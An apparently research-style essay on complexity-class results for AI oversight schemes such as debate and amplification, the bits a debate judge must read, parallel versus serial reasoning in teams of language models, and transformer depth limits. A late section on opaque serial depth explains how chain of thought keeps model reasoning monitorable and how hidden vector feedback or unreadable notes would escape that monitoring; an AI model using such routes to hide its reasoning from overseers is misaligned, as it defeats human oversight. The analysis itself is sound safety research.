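RE contains the problems for which some machine halts and outputs "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. One example is the problem of whether a given program halts. With pointers, Alice can commit to a record of the whole run, however long, and Bob can point to a mistake in it. A program that never halts has no correct record of halting, so if Alice falsely claims that it halts, her record must contain a mistake. Like the result about R for strong HCH, this assumes unlimited storage.

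The results in the black-box column are stronger in one way, since they allow any oracle, but they rely on a stronger assumption, that the provers compete. In the algebra column, the two provers for NEXP may work together to fool the judge.

The 2026 conference paper *How to Avoid Debate* gives proofs that need only a single prover, rather than a debate, for two special cases. In one, the oracle is a simple polynomial, so it has sensible values at numbers outside its usual inputs. In the other, the result doesn't change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, if 900 of 1,000 reviewers approve a plan, a few mistaken reviews don't change the majority.

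The definition of oracle access can also matter. *Affine Relativization* discusses a weaker test, called algebrization, which gives the simulating machine an algebraic extension of the oracle. The one-prover theorem about PSPACE passes this test. The two-prover theorem about NEXP fails if an exponential-time machine may make exponentially long oracle queries, but passes if the queries must have polynomial length. The polynomial limit makes more sense for human judgement, because nobody can read an exponentially long query.

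### How many bits the judge reads

The debate theorem lets the judge read a polynomially long transcript, which could still be millions of pages. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how much of it the judge needs to read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the transcript, that a judge must read in the worst case to decide the function correctly when the honest debater plays well. The judge can choose what to read next after seeing each bit, and the transcript can be any length.

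For a function with a circuit of a given size, they prove that log₂(size) + 3 bits are enough. The size is the number of gates, where each gate combines two bits into one, for example by "and" or "or". Alice argues that the output is 0, and Bob argues that it is 1:

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the output gate, he can give that gate's number instead.
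3. The judge reads the number, then reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If the gate is wrong, or it is the output gate and its value is 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If the output really is 0, Alice can write the correct values, and Bob has no error to find. If the output is 1, correct values at every gate would lead to 1, so Alice has to make an error somewhere to write 0, and Bob finds it.

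With a billion gates, a gate's number takes 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The three values bring the total to 33 bits. Alice's list takes a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and the judge reads three of those bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a debate that follows a path through the circuit, much like the game between Alice and Bob above. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which input to follow until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one bit per level and one more at the end. This works well for shallow circuits, but for a serial computation a million levels deep, the judge would read about a million bits. With a written list, the judge reads only 33 bits for a circuit of a billion gates.

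They call the method with the list cross-examination too, although it differs from the method in the 2020 write-up:

| | Cross-examination in 2020 | Cross-examination in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computation is | In the answers that Alice's copies would give | In a list that Alice writes out |
| What Bob does | Quotes answers from separate copies | Gives the number of one wrong gate |
| What it achieves | Raises the class from PSPACE to NEXP | Reduces how much the judge reads |

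Alice could in theory write out a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates, and the judge would read only 103 bits. Nobody could store that list, but the copies in the 2020 version make it unnecessary.

### The match with PSPACE/poly

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n) can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

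One direction of the proof starts with an ordinary debate about a problem in PSPACE. The judge normally reads the whole transcript and does a polynomial amount of work to reach a verdict. Instead, Alice writes out that work gate by gate, and Bob points to a mistake. If the work takes a trillion gates, the new judge reads 40 bits for the gate's number and three more for the values of its two inputs and its output.

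For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a × log₂ n bits. Each bit has two possible values, so there are fewer than nᵃ places the judge might look. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge never reads, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. Where a skipped round includes a move the honest debater needs, the honest debater imagines an arbitrary move by the opponent. The judge's reading plan fits in a table of polynomial size, which serves as the hint.

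Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input takes about 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a function that depends on every bit of its input, because a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits has fewer than a million possible places to look. Their upper bound also depends on the size of the judge's computation. If it takes n³ gates, the upper bound for a million-bit input is 63 bits, which is still tiny but three times the figure they give.

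It would be hard to prove that any natural problem needs much more than the minimum. Proving that some problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for a problem in NP is only about 5n.

Random choices by the judge don't remove the logarithm in this model. To decide a function that depends on all its inputs, the judge must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits, even if allowed to be wrong a third of the time. This is compatible with an earlier theorem by Condon and colleagues, which Demirci and Say describe, that a judge who tosses logarithmically many coins can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The earlier theorem doesn't count bits read from the input. The newer result does, and its lower bound comes from the need to find the right input bit.

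The count of 33 bits also leaves out the circuit's wiring, which the judge is assumed to know. If the judge had to look up which two gates feed gate 734,112,905, those gates' numbers alone would take another 60 bits. For a Turing machine the wiring is regular, so the judge can find the relevant boxes by simple arithmetic.

Human judgement causes a larger problem. Suppose one of the gates is a supervisor who reads a 3,000-character page and answers "yes" or "no". To check this gate, the judge has to give the supervisor the whole page, which is 24,000 bits at eight bits per character. Bob can't shorten the page by pointing more precisely. Theorists have proved that when machines can use a random oracle, no fixed power of n is enough bits for the judge to decide every problem in NP. The logarithmic bound therefore doesn't relativise, unlike the original debate theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues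 leave open how many bits a judge would need to read when the debate includes questions about human values.

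## What it means to say that a scheme reaches a complexity class

Weak HCH decides exactly the problems in EXP, while a person who works alone in polynomial time decides only those in P. It is tempting to conclude that amplification could make a weak overseer's answers far stronger. Hubinger had something like this in mind when ranking proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, and hoped to learn "how far into the superhuman different systems are able to go". But getting from the theorem to that conclusion takes four assumptions:

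- A human overseer can do roughly what a polynomial-time algorithm can do.
- The trained model is optimal.
- Its training covered every sub-question that the recursion needs.
- The overseer can rely on an optimal model's answers without checking them.

### People and polynomial time

Hubinger assumes that the human H can solve every problem in P and nothing beyond it. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, objected in the comments that this doesn't describe real people. He said he can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, although satisfiability is among the hardest problems in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is a problem in P.

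Gasarch (2015) notes in *Classifying Problems into Complexity Classes* that sorting a list of n items takes roughly n log n steps, which is very modest growth. But sorting a trillion names would need about 40 trillion comparisons, which would take nearly 1.3 million years at one per second.

All of this is consistent with the theory, because complexity classes describe only how the work grows with the size of the problem. Shah's small puzzles are technically in P too, as he admits, because a fixed limit on the number of conditions keeps the work from growing exponentially. His point is that people run out of time and attention at some particular size, which a complexity class doesn't specify.

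Growth rates can be a poor guide to running time at the input sizes that matter. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial, and one that takes 2 to the power n/100 steps is exponential. Yet at n = 1,000, the polynomial algorithm takes 10³⁰ steps and the exponential one takes about a thousand. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only when n passes about 13,750.

*10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory puts no practical bounds on what AI systems or people can do. The theory's results mostly concern deterministic methods that work on every instance, in the limit of large inputs. Someone who only needs a good approximation, or a method that usually works on the instances that come up, may do much better than the complexity class suggests.

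An algorithm can also exist without anyone knowing what it is. One commenter gives the example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This takes constant time, because the proof can be stored in the program. In that sense the program already existed in 1900, when nobody could have written it. The commenter also imagines an AI that finds a new way to estimate the efficiency of a wind turbine. If the method runs in polynomial time, the problem was always in P, so solving it doesn't raise the AI's rank by complexity class, even though finding such methods could be one of the most useful things an AI does.

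So the assumption is false if taken literally. Irving and colleagues present it more cautiously in the debate paper, as a way to "gain intuition" about a game meant for human judges. The EXP proof also depends on the assumption less than it first appears to. H only has to look up an entry in a machine's table, do simple arithmetic on the numbers of steps and cells, and write a few short questions. A careful person could do that for numbers of a hundred bits without being able to solve every problem in P. The assumptions about the model are much harder to defend.

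### An optimum that no machine can reach

One commenter turned the size of the classes into an argument against the proposals:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At their optimum, HCH, debate, market making and recursive reward modelling would solve such problems.
3. So nobody can build a machine that behaves as any of these would at its optimum.
4. The existing arguments that these proposals are safe are about how they behave at the optimum.
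5. So those arguments don't show that the systems people actually train would be safe.

Taken literally, the argument's first premise is false, because an ordinary computer can run an exponential-time algorithm and will even finish on small inputs. The commenter replied that "can" meant "can in practice". Someone else pointed out that the argument assumes PSPACE isn't contained in P, which nobody has proved. That objection is fair for debate, but Hubinger's later result places amplification at EXP, which is provably larger than P.

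Shah's main reply was that the theorems are analogies, in which P stands for whatever H can do. On that reading, the argument assumes that nobody can build a machine that solves problems H can't, which is much less plausible. The commenter answered that the post seems to mean P literally, since its proofs have H solve problems that are in P but aren't typical human problems. Shah thought the literal reading led to an absurd conclusion, because if people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside it, then no machine can solve a problem that people can't.

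Hubinger ended up agreeing with parts of both views. In Hubinger's view, the proofs are "something like analogies" that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory. Hubinger also accepted that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but didn't think this was bad news for the proposals, only that they also need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

Even if we treat the theorems as analogies, a trained model can still differ from the optimum they describe. Suppose M answers every question within a second, and someone asks for the verdict of a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. M can't carry out the run in that time, so unless there is a shortcut, its answer comes from something else, perhaps a guess or a pattern that held for shorter runs. The theorem describes what an optimal M would answer, so we can't use it to predict how this M behaves. A proposal that reaches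 a larger class can leave a wider gap between the optimum and the trained model. Of the proposals in Hubinger's list, only plain imitation has an optimum that a polynomial-time machine can always match, because in imitation M only has to do what H does alone.

However, the commenter's argument applies only to strategies that need that much computing. "Accesses EXP" means that H has some strategy for each problem in EXP, and for the hardest of those problems the optimal model is infeasible. H can also use the same training method for easier problems. If H adds up a thousand numbers by asking M for the sum of each half, a small program can give every answer that an optimal M would. For tasks like this, the optimal model may be a reasonable guide to the trained one, though we would still need to show that training got close to the optimum.

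Shah also defended results about the optimum by comparing them with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Some reinforcement learning algorithms would provably find the best behaviour given unlimited data, computing and model capacity. No real system meets those conditions, but Shah has more faith in a practical algorithm if it is based on one with such a proof.

This seems right, because a proof about the optimum can find faults that more training wouldn't fix. For example, because of the error in Hubinger's EXP rules, even a perfect M would learn to give the same wrong answers as H. A correct proof rules out such faults, but not mistakes that come from imperfect training.

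### Training on every question

The EXP proof requires M to agree with H on every question in the recursion. A real training run uses a finite number of questions, so the number of questions in the recursion matters.

If a question uses 50 bits to name a step and 50 bits to name a cell, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible questions. Training that covered a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years to cover them all. H can't skip most of them, because when every reasoner asks about the three cells above its own, a question about the last step depends on at least half of the grid.

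A hundred bits is also very little for a problem in EXP. If a machine runs for 2^(n²) steps, questions reach this length when the input has only seven symbols.

Training also has to work through the steps in order. With 2⁵⁰ steps and one round of training per second, that would take about 36 million years.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee a right answer to every question. Suppose all 2¹⁰⁰ questions are equally likely, and M is perfect on every question except the one the user cares about, where it gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand. Using natural logarithms, the average loss is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Nobody could tell this apart from zero by sampling questions, yet M will almost certainly give the user a wrong answer. The theorem covers only models whose loss is exactly zero.

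M could learn a general rule without seeing every question. For example, a short program that simulates the machine would answer all 2¹⁰⁰ questions correctly. But it would take about 10¹⁵ steps to answer questions about the end of the run, and for the hardest problems in EXP, no algorithm can avoid exponential time as the inputs grow. M could save time by looking up stored answers, but the full table would take up about 1.6 × 10²⁹ bytes, even at one bit per answer.

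For smaller tasks, whether a model learns the general rule has to be tested by experiment. In the Go experiment by Yang and colleagues, the recursive network clearly learned something general, but it still made errors in most searches longer than those in training. The induction, however, assumes that M answers every question correctly.

### Trusting the optimum without checking it

Even if training reached the optimum, H would have to decide whether to believe an answer that took far more work than H could repeat. Hubinger's definition settles this question by assumption, since it requires correct answers only from an optimal model. In Shah's words, the point is to reduce "trusting the model" to "trusting that the model has reached the optimal equilibrium".

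For debate, the assumption of perfect play makes the difference between NP and PSPACE. In the game between Alice and Bob, with 20 moves and ten choices at each move, the judge must assume perfect play to conclude from the record of one game Alice won that she could force a win.

To prove it without that assumption, Alice could write out her reply to everything Bob might do. Bob has ten moves with ten choices each, so her plan would have to cover 10¹⁰ games. In a game of 200 moves, it would have to cover 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody knows a form of proof for games of this kind that is always short enough for the judge to read.

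If the judge accepts only answers that a polynomial-length text can prove, no matter who wrote it, then the problems where the judge can confirm a "yes" are, by definition, those in NP. Confirming a "no" would require a short proof of "no", which many problems in NP don't seem to have.

Hubinger cites the debate paper for the drop to NP. A commenter couldn't find the statement there and decided that Hubinger probably meant this ordinary fact about checking proofs.

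The drop also depends on what counts as checking. The same commenter brought up interactive proofs, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates with a super-intelligent alien who could convince us that White has a winning strategy in chess. The judge doesn't have to assume the alien is honest or plays well. But this method breaks down when the question depends on human judgement, as in the example of the supervisor's approval.

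In amplification, H can at least test whether M's answers fit together. H picks a box in the grid of cells against time, asks M about it and the three boxes above it, and checks the answers against the machine's table. If M is right about the input but wrong about the verdict, at least one box must fail this test. However, there may be only one failing box among 2¹⁰⁰, so random testing would almost never find it. A capable opponent could point to it, which is a good reason to add an opposing debater. But the judge then has to trust that the opponent can find the mistake, and with obfuscated arguments even a very capable debater may not find it.

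### What a class result can settle

The theorems are most useful against claims that something is impossible in principle, because one idealised counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, even though nobody could build it. The debate theorem shows that competition between perfect players can give a judge right answers to problems outside NP, even though the judge couldn't check a proof alone. The recursion on single cells shows that workers with short messages can handle a computation whose memory is too long to write down.

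They also help compare mechanisms. With the same judge and the same assumption of perfect play, adding a second debater and a polynomial number of turns takes the class from NP to PSPACE, and questioning separate copies takes it to NEXP. This shows what each addition contributes, but it doesn't mean that amplification, at EXP, would do better than ordinary debate, at PSPACE, on any real task. Shah finds the debate proof more convincing than the proofs for the other proposals, because those simulate Turing machines, which he doesn't expect any of the proposals to do in practice. The debate proof works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also why people hope that real debates will reward honesty.

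Theorems about what can't be done often survive idealisation better than theorems about what can. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* considers a group of agents, including humans, who must approximately agree on a number of objectives with high probability. It proves that once there are enough agents or objectives, some communication overhead is unavoidable, however much computing power or rationality the agents have. Assuming unlimited computing power strengthens this result, because real agents can't avoid what perfect reasoners can't, as long as the model fits their situation. The same assumption weakens Hubinger's results, because real systems may be unable to do what an unlimited model can.

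A class result doesn't establish how capable a system is. Two systems could both follow a strategy that reaches EXP, while one fails after twenty steps and the other works for a trillion. The class is the same whether each call takes a second or a year. For the million rows of a hundred squares, we can't work out from the class how long the workers would need or whether extra workers would help.

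## Whether a tree can finish sooner than a chain

The chain of workers needs about 28.5 years for the million rows of squares, and asking for single squares doesn't shorten the wait. Savitch's recursion finishes sooner than a chain if every caller asks its questions at the same time, but it may need 10³³ workers for a run of only 1,024 steps. To be useful, a tree has to shorten the wait with a number of workers that someone could supply, and whether it can do so depends on the computation.

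### Reporting on every possible start

A worker in the middle of a run doesn't know which state her stretch starts from. But she can work out where her steps would lead from each possible starting state and write the results in a table. A third worker can then combine the tables for two neighbouring stretches.

Suppose the state is a number from 0 to 7, which takes three bits. The instructions are "add 3", "double", "add 1" and "triple", and after each one we keep only the remainder on dividing by 8. One worker reports on the first two instructions and another on the last two:

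| Starting state | Result of instructions 1 and 2 | Result of instructions 3 and 4 | Combined report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

To fill in the last column, the third worker takes each result from the first report and looks it up in the second. For example, the first two instructions lead from 0 to 6, and the last two lead from 6 to 5, so all four lead from 0 to 5. The second worker could finish her report without waiting for the first worker.

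Each report has eight rows of three bits, or 24 bits, however many steps it covers. For a million instructions, a million workers each report on one instruction, and other workers combine the reports in pairs. The combining takes 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At fifteen minutes per call, the critical path is 21 calls, or five and a quarter hours. The tree makes about two million calls, twice as many as the chain, and each worker follows eight possible states instead of one. With only a thousand workers, each could report on a thousand instructions, and ten levels of combining would be enough.

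If every step applies the same rule, the workers can also reuse reports. Combining a report with itself doubles the number of steps it covers, so 25 combinations are enough to cover exactly a million steps.

The problem is that the reports grow exponentially with the size of the state. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so a full report has 2ᵇ rows of b bits each. That is 10,240 bits for a 10-bit state, which fits on a page, and about 21 million bits for a 20-bit state. For a ring of a hundred squares, each report has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is too many to write.

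Some computations on long states have much shorter reports. If the state is a running total, a report can be as short as "adds 37", however large the total is. For a shuffle of 64 items, a report only has to list where the item in each place ends up, although the items have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders.

The ring has rules like this too. Suppose a new square is black when exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black. Each black square in the first row then spreads a pattern, and a later square is black if it lies in an odd number of these patterns. Since the ring looks the same from every square, for any number of rows a single pattern of a hundred squares describes their effect. For this rule, combining patterns 25 times can replace computing a million rows. The original example ruled out such shortcuts by assumption.

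### The circuit value problem

Complexity theorists say a problem is in NC if polynomially many workers can solve it in a time bounded by a fixed power of log n. If n is a million, log n is about 20, its square about 400 and its cube about 8,000. Following a fixed-size state through n instructions is in NC, because the workers can combine reports. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one worker could do all the work alone in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC.

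The standard test case is the circuit value problem, which asks for a circuit's output given the circuit and the values of its inputs. One worker can evaluate the gates in order, in time roughly proportional to the number of gates (Williams, 2025, *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*). Many workers can finish much sooner if the circuit is shallow. For example, a million gates in 20 levels take 20 rounds, with about 50,000 gates in each.

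A tree can evaluate some deep circuits quickly. If a million gates form a line, and each gate combines the previous gate's output with one new input bit, only one bit passes from gate to gate. The workers can therefore write reports with two rows, one for each possible incoming bit, and combine them in 20 levels. The circuits that nobody knows how to evaluate quickly are deep and carry many bits from one layer to the next.

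Every problem in P can take the form of such a circuit. In the grid of cells against time for a machine that solves the problem, a small group of gates replaces each box and computes its contents from the three boxes above. All the groups are alike, so many workers can build the circuit quickly. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore give one for every problem in P. A problem in P with this property is P-complete.

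If P and NC differ, no P-complete problem is in NC. For the circuit value problem, this would mean that with polynomially many workers, the worst-case waiting time grows faster than any fixed power of log n. However, several stronger conclusions would not follow:

- A large speed-up might still be possible. Finishing T steps in √T rounds would turn a million rounds into a thousand, and this is compatible with P and NC being different.
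- Most instances that come up in practice might be easy, because the classes concern the worst case.
- Exponentially many workers might still finish quickly, as they do in Savitch's recursion.

For reasoners, waiting time has to include the steps inside each call. If one call may do polynomial work, a single reasoner can evaluate the whole circuit, which reduces the tree to one level but doesn't shorten the wait.

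*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to machine learning. It calls a problem "inherently serial" if circuits of polynomial width can't solve it in a depth bounded by a power of log n, which amounts to being outside NC. The paper hypothesizes that progress on many important problems requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computing. It compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. The total work may be the same, but extra workers can fill in the easy puzzles at the same time, while in the hard one each blank depends on others.

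Their examples include Rule 110, one of the 256 possible rules for the ring of squares. They write that finding a square in a later row requires going through every step in order. This claim is stronger than the theory supports. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete when the number of rows is polynomial in the length of the input, so a very fast parallel method is impossible if P and NC differ. But that doesn't rule out skipping some of the steps, and no one has proved that P and NC differ.

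Liu and colleagues' other examples include the motion of many interacting bodies, decisions made in sequence, and answering mathematical questions. They acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most practical cases of a serial problem, or give a close enough answer.

### A small speed-up for every computation

Branching can shorten any long run, even when its reports are too big to write. In 1985, Dymond and Tompa proved that a branching machine can reproduce T steps of an ordinary Turing machine in time proportional to T/log T. *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?* (Mak, 1993) extended this result to machines with other kinds of memory.

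1. Split the run at its midpoint. Apart from the machine's state and head position, the second half depends on the first only through memory cells that both halves visit.
2. If there are few such cells, guess what they contain at the midpoint. One group of processes checks the guess against the first half, while another starts the second half on the assumption that the guess is right.
3. If there are many such cells, writing a guess takes too long, so do the two halves one after the other. However, each step can depend directly on only a few earlier steps. If many of these links cross the midpoint, fewer are left inside the halves, which makes the halves easier to split.

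The saving is so small because, in the third case, a computation can depend on earlier results so often that the machine can rarely run two halves in parallel.

For a million steps, log T is about 20, so if we ignore constant factors, the chain's 28.5 years would fall to about 17 months. But this speedup depends on guessing, and workers who don't know which guess is right have to try them all. A branching machine that runs for t steps can start up to 2ᵗ processes. When t is 50,000, that number has more than 15,000 digits.

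Dymond and Tompa also showed that a parallel computer with shared memory can finish in time proportional to √T. At fifteen minutes per parallel step, a million-step computation would take about ten and a half days, but this method also needs exponentially many processors.

Williams's *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits* answers an earlier question about what a polynomial number of processors could achieve. Its method again finishes in time proportional to T/log T, but the result doesn't carry over easily to trees of reasoners. In Williams's circuits, one gate can check in a single step whether any of a huge number of inputs is 1. Reasoners who compare answers two at a time need about log m levels to do this for m answers, so replacing each large gate with a tree of reasoners can cancel the whole gain.

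No known general method makes a tree much faster than a chain with a practical number of workers. A tree that finishes much sooner has to use a particular property of the task, such as needing only short reports from workers.

### What a team of language models can gain

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) ask which tasks a group of language models can speed up. In their setup, w agents divide an input of N symbols equally. Each agent is a transformer with a limited number of layers and sees only its own share of the input, the text it writes and the messages it receives. At each step, an agent can write one token of reasoning or send one token, either to one other agent or to all of them. It can receive only one token at a time. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer.

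They measure the total number of moments at which agents are active, which is a form of total work; the number of messages sent; and the longest path through the reasoning and messages, which is the critical path.

Their first result is that extra agents can't reduce total work by more than a constant factor. A single agent can simulate the team by taking each member's turn in order and labelling every token with that member's name. This agent needs a context large enough for the input and everyone's text, so the result doesn't show that one short-context agent could replace the team. But it does show that any time saved must come from working in parallel, not from doing less work. With w agents, the critical path is at least the total work divided by w.

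Saving time also requires messages. If a fixed number of messages is always enough, however finely the agents divide the input, a single agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps. That leaves three possibilities, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues find a natural task for each:

| Task | Total work | Critical path | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value that goes with a given key | Proportional to w | Constant | Constant |
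| State tracking: follow a fixed-size state through N operations | Proportional to N | At most proportional to N/w + log w | Proportional to w |
| k-hop questions: follow k links from fact to fact | At most proportional to w × k | At most proportional to k | Proportional to k |

Recall is easy because a transformer can search its whole context in one step. Dividing a long list among agents lets them handle more text, but is no faster than using one agent that could read it all. The number of messages stays constant only if agents that find nothing stay silent. In the detailed proof, they send a "null" reply, so every agent would send a message.

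State tracking is the case where a team finishes sooner. Each agent combines the operations in its own share and sends the result to a neighbour, and the results are then combined in pairs, as the 24-bit reports were. For a million operations and a thousand agents, this takes about a thousand steps and ten rounds of combining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that for a broad group of these problems, the critical path can't be shorter than a constant times N/w. Their proof assumes that the set of possible operations stays fixed as N grows, so the bounds don't show the effect of its size. The theorem technically applies to the ring of a hundred squares, but the constant makes the bound useless there.

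A k-hop question might be "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" The manager asks every agent who George's friend is. When one replies "Mary", the manager asks who Mary's boss is. Extra agents don't help in the worst case, because the relevant facts may alternate between two agents, who must then exchange an amount of information proportional to k. Each token carries only about log(N + k) bits, so the critical path is at least proportional to k/log(N + k).

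Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these protocols mainly on two language models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They fixed the order of the messages in advance and repeated most tests 100 times. They compared the protocols with a vote among eight agents that each saw the whole input.

| Task | Sizes | Result for the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 16 to 2,048 pairs | Voting was sometimes better on shorter lists, and dividing the list was better on longer ones |
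| Is the number of 1s even or odd? | 16 to 512 bits | Combining results in a tree was the most accurate method, especially on long strings |
| k-hop questions | 4 to 20 links | Asking one link at a time was usually more accurate, though voting sometimes won with four links |

Waiting time was estimated from the number of tokens at each level. In the even-or-odd test, more communication generally shortened the critical path, as the theory predicts. When communication was highest, the path grew slightly longer because the models spent tokens repeating the question and explaining their procedure. For k-hop questions, the critical path grew with the number of links.

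In another test, models had to track five balls through 4 to 12 swaps. The task is well suited to testing state reports, since a report only has to list five positions. But each worker was prompted to start from the positions left by the previous worker, so even the version called "prefix sum" worked as a chain. The test therefore doesn't show whether language models can combine reports on stretches whose starting states they don't know.

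Voting among agents can correct random mistakes, but it doesn't shorten the computation as a tree does. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each agent may write only about log N tokens, deciding by vote whether a string of N bits has an even number of 1s requires nearly exponentially many agents. A tree of N agents can decide this in the same time.

Other experiments suggest that teams do badly when a task doesn't divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. These are relative changes, so a 70% drop would take a success rate of 50% down to 15%. Kim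 and colleagues think the teams used too much of their budget on coordination. They measured success rather than elapsed time, so a team with a larger budget might still finish a serial task sooner, although extra messages and agents don't remove the dependence between the steps.

### How far one model gets before it has to write

A language model also does some work in parallel and some serially. It produces each token in a forward pass, which sends the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but can start only after the layer below has finished. Longer text therefore adds parallel work but doesn't add layers.

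Merrill and Sabharwal, among others, related this to TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with polynomially many gates and a fixed number of levels, where a gate may also check whether most of its inputs are 1. As Liu and colleagues summarise the results, a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this limit because each new token becomes input to another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Li and colleagues in 2024, proved that this extra serial work lets transformers solve more problems.

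TC⁰ lies inside NC, and most theorists believe it is much smaller. Tracking five balls through N swaps shows the difference. A tree can do it in about log N levels, but if the usual beliefs about these classes are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it in one pass for every N. So a tree can very quickly finish some tasks that are too deep for a single pass.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues proved a limit on transformers that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains that the limit concerns chains of dependent look-ups whose length grows with the number of layers, L. A transformer can't solve them in one pass if the number of attention heads, times their width, times the precision in bits, is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is the prompt's length in tokens. The theorem doesn't cover prompts of realistic length.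 If the product is 1,000, even a two-layer model is covered only for prompts of at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens.

For actual models, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest sequence of operations between points where a person can read what the model is doing. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding up 1,000 numbers counts as ten levels of pairs. For Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, they find these upper limits at the longest supported inputs:

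| Model | Serial operations in one pass, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the largest model's limit. If a computation really needed a million such operations in sequence, this model would need at least 86 passes, and probably far more, because a trained model can't use every level of its arithmetic for the task.

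Brown-Cohen and colleagues are interested in this limit because it forces long serial reasoning into text that people can monitor. The limit depends on the model's design. If a model fed its internal vectors back into itself instead of words, a thousand hidden steps could multiply the unreadable serial work by about a thousand. If it could also keep unreadable notes from one query to the next, there would be no fixed limit. They also point out that someone has to decide what counts as readable, and that readable text may not explain everything the model does.

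Written reasoning is a chain in which each token can be generated only after the one before it, so long reasoning takes a long time. *Parason* (2026) describes a way to turn finished reasoning into examples with parallel branches. The method marks the parts that can run at the same time, the separate branches, and the summary that combines them. The possible speedup depends on how much of the reasoning has to stay in order. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is strictly serial, no number of branches can make the whole more than ten times faster. A model that tries twenty separate approaches to a proof may therefore gain much more from branching than one that works through Rule 110 row by row.

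## How small the contexts can be

Branching rarely shortens the running time, but it might reduce the total memory the workers need, though small contexts alone don't guarantee that. In the recursion on single cells, a question about a run of a trillion steps needs only about 80 bits to name a step and a cell. But up to a trillion callers may be waiting at once, and together they would store about 80 trillion bits. A single worker that kept the whole tape would need only about a trillion bits, because the head reaches at most one new cell per step.

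The question is therefore how little global space is enough for a run of t steps, counting the notes of waiting callers. The input doesn't count, because workers can reread it but can't write on it. Workers may also discard a result and recompute it later.

### Throwing results away

In *On Time Versus Space* (1977), Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved that memory proportional to t/log t is enough to simulate t steps of a multitape machine, which has a fixed number of tapes with a head on each. They divided the tapes into blocks of t^(2/3) cells and the run into t^(1/3) stretches of t^(2/3) steps, so a run of 10¹² steps has 10,000 stretches and each block has 100 million cells. They also modified the machine so that its heads move from one block to another only at the end of a stretch.

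To carry out a stretch, a worker needs the machine's state and head positions at the end of the previous stretch. She also needs the contents of the block under each head, as they were after the last stretch that visited that block. With k tapes, this information comes from at most k + 1 earlier stretches.

Hopcroft and colleagues treat the choice of which results to keep as a pebble game. A pebble on a stretch means its result is in memory. The worker may place a pebble on a stretch if every stretch it depends on has one, and may remove a pebble at any time. The aim is to place a pebble on the last stretch with as few pebbles as possible in use at once.

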